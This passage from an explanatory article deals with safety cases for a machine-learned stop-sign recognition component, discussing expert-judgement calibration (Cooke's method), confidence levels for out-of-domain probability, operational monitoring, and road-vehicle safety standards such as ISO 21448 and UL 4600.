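The mismatch score is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would score at least this large a mismatch by chance. As a simpler illustration, suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten questions. On average, one true value will fall outside its range. The probability that three or more do is 0.07, and the probability that five or more do is 0.002.

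Experts also receive an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The analyst multiplies each expert's accuracy and information scores to get a weight, sets the weight to zero for experts below a certain accuracy, and takes the weighted average of the remaining experts' distributions. Accuracy scores differ between experts by factors of thousands or more, while information scores usually differ by a factor of about three, so an expert cannot make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges.

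Colson and Cooke describe a panel of nine specialists on the ecology of the Great Lakes who answered 13 calibration questions. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion. Only two specialists received any weight. The weighted combination scored 0.928 for accuracy, while an equal-weight combination scored 0.044.

SHELF lets experts correct each other's mistakes in discussion, but a forceful colleague may also sway the group. Cooke's method measures each expert's track record, but only on questions that resemble the one of interest. There may be good calibration questions about garages, but it is hard to think of any that would show who can predict a redesign of the German stop sign.

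### How often experts' limits hold

Most experts give ranges that are too narrow. In 33 studies that used Cooke's method, 233 of 320 experts had accuracy scores too low to blame on chance at the usual 5% level, and about a fifth of the studies had no expert who passed. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) added more studies and found that about three quarters of 530 experts failed.

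The form of the question has some effect on how well experts' confidence matches their accuracy. *How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a study in which experts first gave a range and then rated their confidence in it. Their 80% ranges contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier studies.

For p_OOS, only the upper limits matter. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) reports every result from a panel of 20 ice-sheet experts who answered 16 calibration questions. In at least 61 of the 320 answers (19%), the true value was above the expert's 95th percentile, which should happen only 5% of the time.

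The experts also tended to be wrong on the same questions. On one question, 15 of the 20 set their 95th percentile too low. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in the results, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Adding experts to a panel therefore gives little protection against such errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels and found that the average error of their forecasts did not fall as the number of experts rose.

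Performance weights help, but less than the Great Lakes case suggests. Cooke and colleagues tested them on calibration questions not used to set the weights, and performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score in 42 of 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, while the average accuracy score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). This trade-off may suit a forecaster, but it is less useful to a safety engineer, who needs a reliable limit more than a narrow range.

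A more suitable rule for safety might be to take the highest upper limit that any expert gives. In the ice-sheet panel, the true value would not have exceeded this limit on any of the 16 questions. But 16 successes show only that the rule fails at most 17% of the time, at a confidence level of 0.95. The rule would also often give very high values.

Developers could also multiply the experts' figure by ten. If the experts put a cause at 0.00002, the result of 0.0002 still fits within a p_OOS of 0.0005. But no factor is safe in general. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, examined roughly 5,000 expert ranges and found significant differences in overconfidence between studies, between experts and between questions. Errors can be especially large for very small quantities. In Cooke's 40 panels, the average forecast for one such quantity was wrong by a factor of about 100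 million.

### Sharing out a confidence of 0.9999

For the bound on the component's miss probability to hold at a confidence level of 0.9999, the test and the estimate of p_OOS each need a level of 0.99995 if they share the permitted chance of error equally.

This makes little difference to the test. With p_OOS at 0.0005, the component may miss 104 signs in 100,000 images instead of 106. Fleet records can also meet the stricter level with a modest increase, from 18,400 encounters without an out-of-scope use to about 19,800.

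No record of expert judgement is nearly enough to show the reliability needed here. In the studies behind Cooke's method, experts gave 95th percentiles, so the results cannot show how reliable their 99.995th percentiles would be. Even if they had given 99.995th percentiles, there would be too few forecasts. Showing that such limits fail at most once in 20,000 times, even at a confidence level of only 0.95, would take about 60,000 independent forecasts without a failure. The data set that Nane and Cooke analysed has 6,761, and they are not independent. Dividing the allowance unequally doesn't solve the problem either, because the expert part would need at least 0.9999 even if the test used none of the allowance.

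The honest course is to state a lower level. Suppose the record of a cautious panel justifies 0.95 for the experts' part. The level for the whole bound is then also about 0.95, and testing on more images cannot raise it. What this means for safety depends on how bad things could be in the other 5% of cases. If p_OOS could then be anything up to 1, the average miss probability, treating 0.95 as a degree of belief, might be as high as

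0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.052,

which is 26 times the target. If developers can guarantee that p_OOS never exceeds 0.01, the miss probability in the bad cases is at most about 0.0115, and the average falls to about 0.0025. That is still above the target, but only by a quarter.

A dependable ceiling on p_OOS is therefore more useful than a bolder claim about the experts. Developers might get one by using a GPS check to switch the component off abroad, together with the ability to switch it off across the whole fleet if a sign changes. In the assurance case, they could then separately state the test result at 0.9999, the experts' limit at 0.95, and the ceiling with the reasons for trusting it, because a single figure of 0.9999 would hide the weakest part.

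### Noticing change in time

Even a good estimate goes out of date. Hodge and colleagues write that a safety case must include evidence that the system will stay safe throughout its deployment, and that developers should monitor whether their assumptions still hold.

Monitoring works for slow changes, but small shifts in p_OOS are hard to detect. Suppose p_OOS rises from 0.0003 to 0.0005. In 100,000 randomly chosen encounters, reviewers would find 50 out-of-scope cases on average instead of 30. If they raise an alarm only when they find more than 40, they will miss the change about one time in 12.

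Sudden changes happen too fast for any survey to track. If authorities began to replace one stop sign in 20 each year with a new design, the new signs would use up a margin of 0.0002 in about a day and a half.

For such changes, developers must rely on advance notice, such as the official publication of a new sign design. A contract can also require the camera supplier to announce lens changes. Someone must still read the notice and act on it. The specification for "public streets in Germany" helps protect against missed notices, because permission to use the component ends in December 2027 unless a survey confirms that the signs are unchanged. If the responsible engineer leaves and nobody does the survey, the component switches off, whereas an open-ended permission would leave it running.

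Notices and surveys will not catch a sudden, unannounced change, such as a supplier altering a lens coating. Developers can test the cameras they receive for a changed coating, but this premise remains an assumption for changes they have not imagined.

### Reducing the risk that remains

Kläs and colleagues base only part of the safety case on a calculated probability. In earlier work, they divided the argument into two branches. In the numerical branch, developers show that the failure probability is below a target. In the other, developers show that they have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning that further measures would cost more than their benefit could justify.

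Each branch makes up for a weakness in the other. If a target is easy to meet, the numerical branch gives a maker no reason to exceed it. Kläs and colleagues mention a safety warning that addresses a very small risk. Its numerical target may be undemanding, because even a warning that often fails to appear is better than none, but the maker should still remove the faults it can at reasonable cost.

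The branch on practicable measures does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A maker could take every practicable precaution and still have a p_OOS of 0.01, five times the target for the component. Kläs and colleagues reject a similar shortcut for faulty data labels. They include the remaining errors in the calculation because practitioners told them that reducing such errors to a negligible level would usually cost far more than is reasonable.

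The second branch is also the natural place for measures whose effect nobody can quantify. A detector for unfamiliar images may not count towards the calculation of p_OOS, but if it is inexpensive and raises few false alarms, developers would need a good reason to leave it out. Similarly, if a panel warns of a possible new sign design, developers may distrust the panel's probability and still arrange for someone to watch for the design.

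Aviation has long had a comparable division. Pai explains that hardware has numerical targets, whereas the guidance for software requires a more rigorous development process the more serious a failure would be. Pai expects regulators to require both numerical targets and a rigorous process for learned components.

### Guidance on operation outside the domain

Published guidance mostly addresses how developers should plan for use outside the domain, not how probable that use is. According to Kläs and colleagues, the University of York's 2021 AMLAS guidance, which covers individual learned components, requires evidence that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, a documented justification for any shortcomings, and sufficient monitoring of inputs, outputs and assumptions in operation. It does not express these shortcomings as a probability.

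York's companion guidance, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system and has a separate stage for operation outside the defined context. Developers have to show how the system will recognise that it is leaving this context and how it will keep the risk acceptable when it does. For the stop-sign component, they would have to explain what the car does at the French border, even with a p_OOS of 0.0005.

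Among the standards for road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) comes closest to the numerical approach. It concerns harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. Manufacturers must reduce the known hazardous scenarios and provide evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough to meet acceptance criteria they set beforehand. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and keep monitoring the system after release. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds requirements for AI in road vehicles, including an assurance argument, attention to the data, and safety measures during operation.

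UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires a safety case to cover, among other topics, how the vehicle detects that it has left its operational design domain and what it does next. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements from operation that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

None of these documents sets a maximum for p_OOS, so a maker who calculates one goes beyond them. The figure could still serve as an indicator in the sense of UL 4600. The maker would inspect a random sample of encounters every month, combine the results from the past year, and investigate if the out-of-scope share reached, say, 0.0004, which is below the 0.0005 that the safety case allows.
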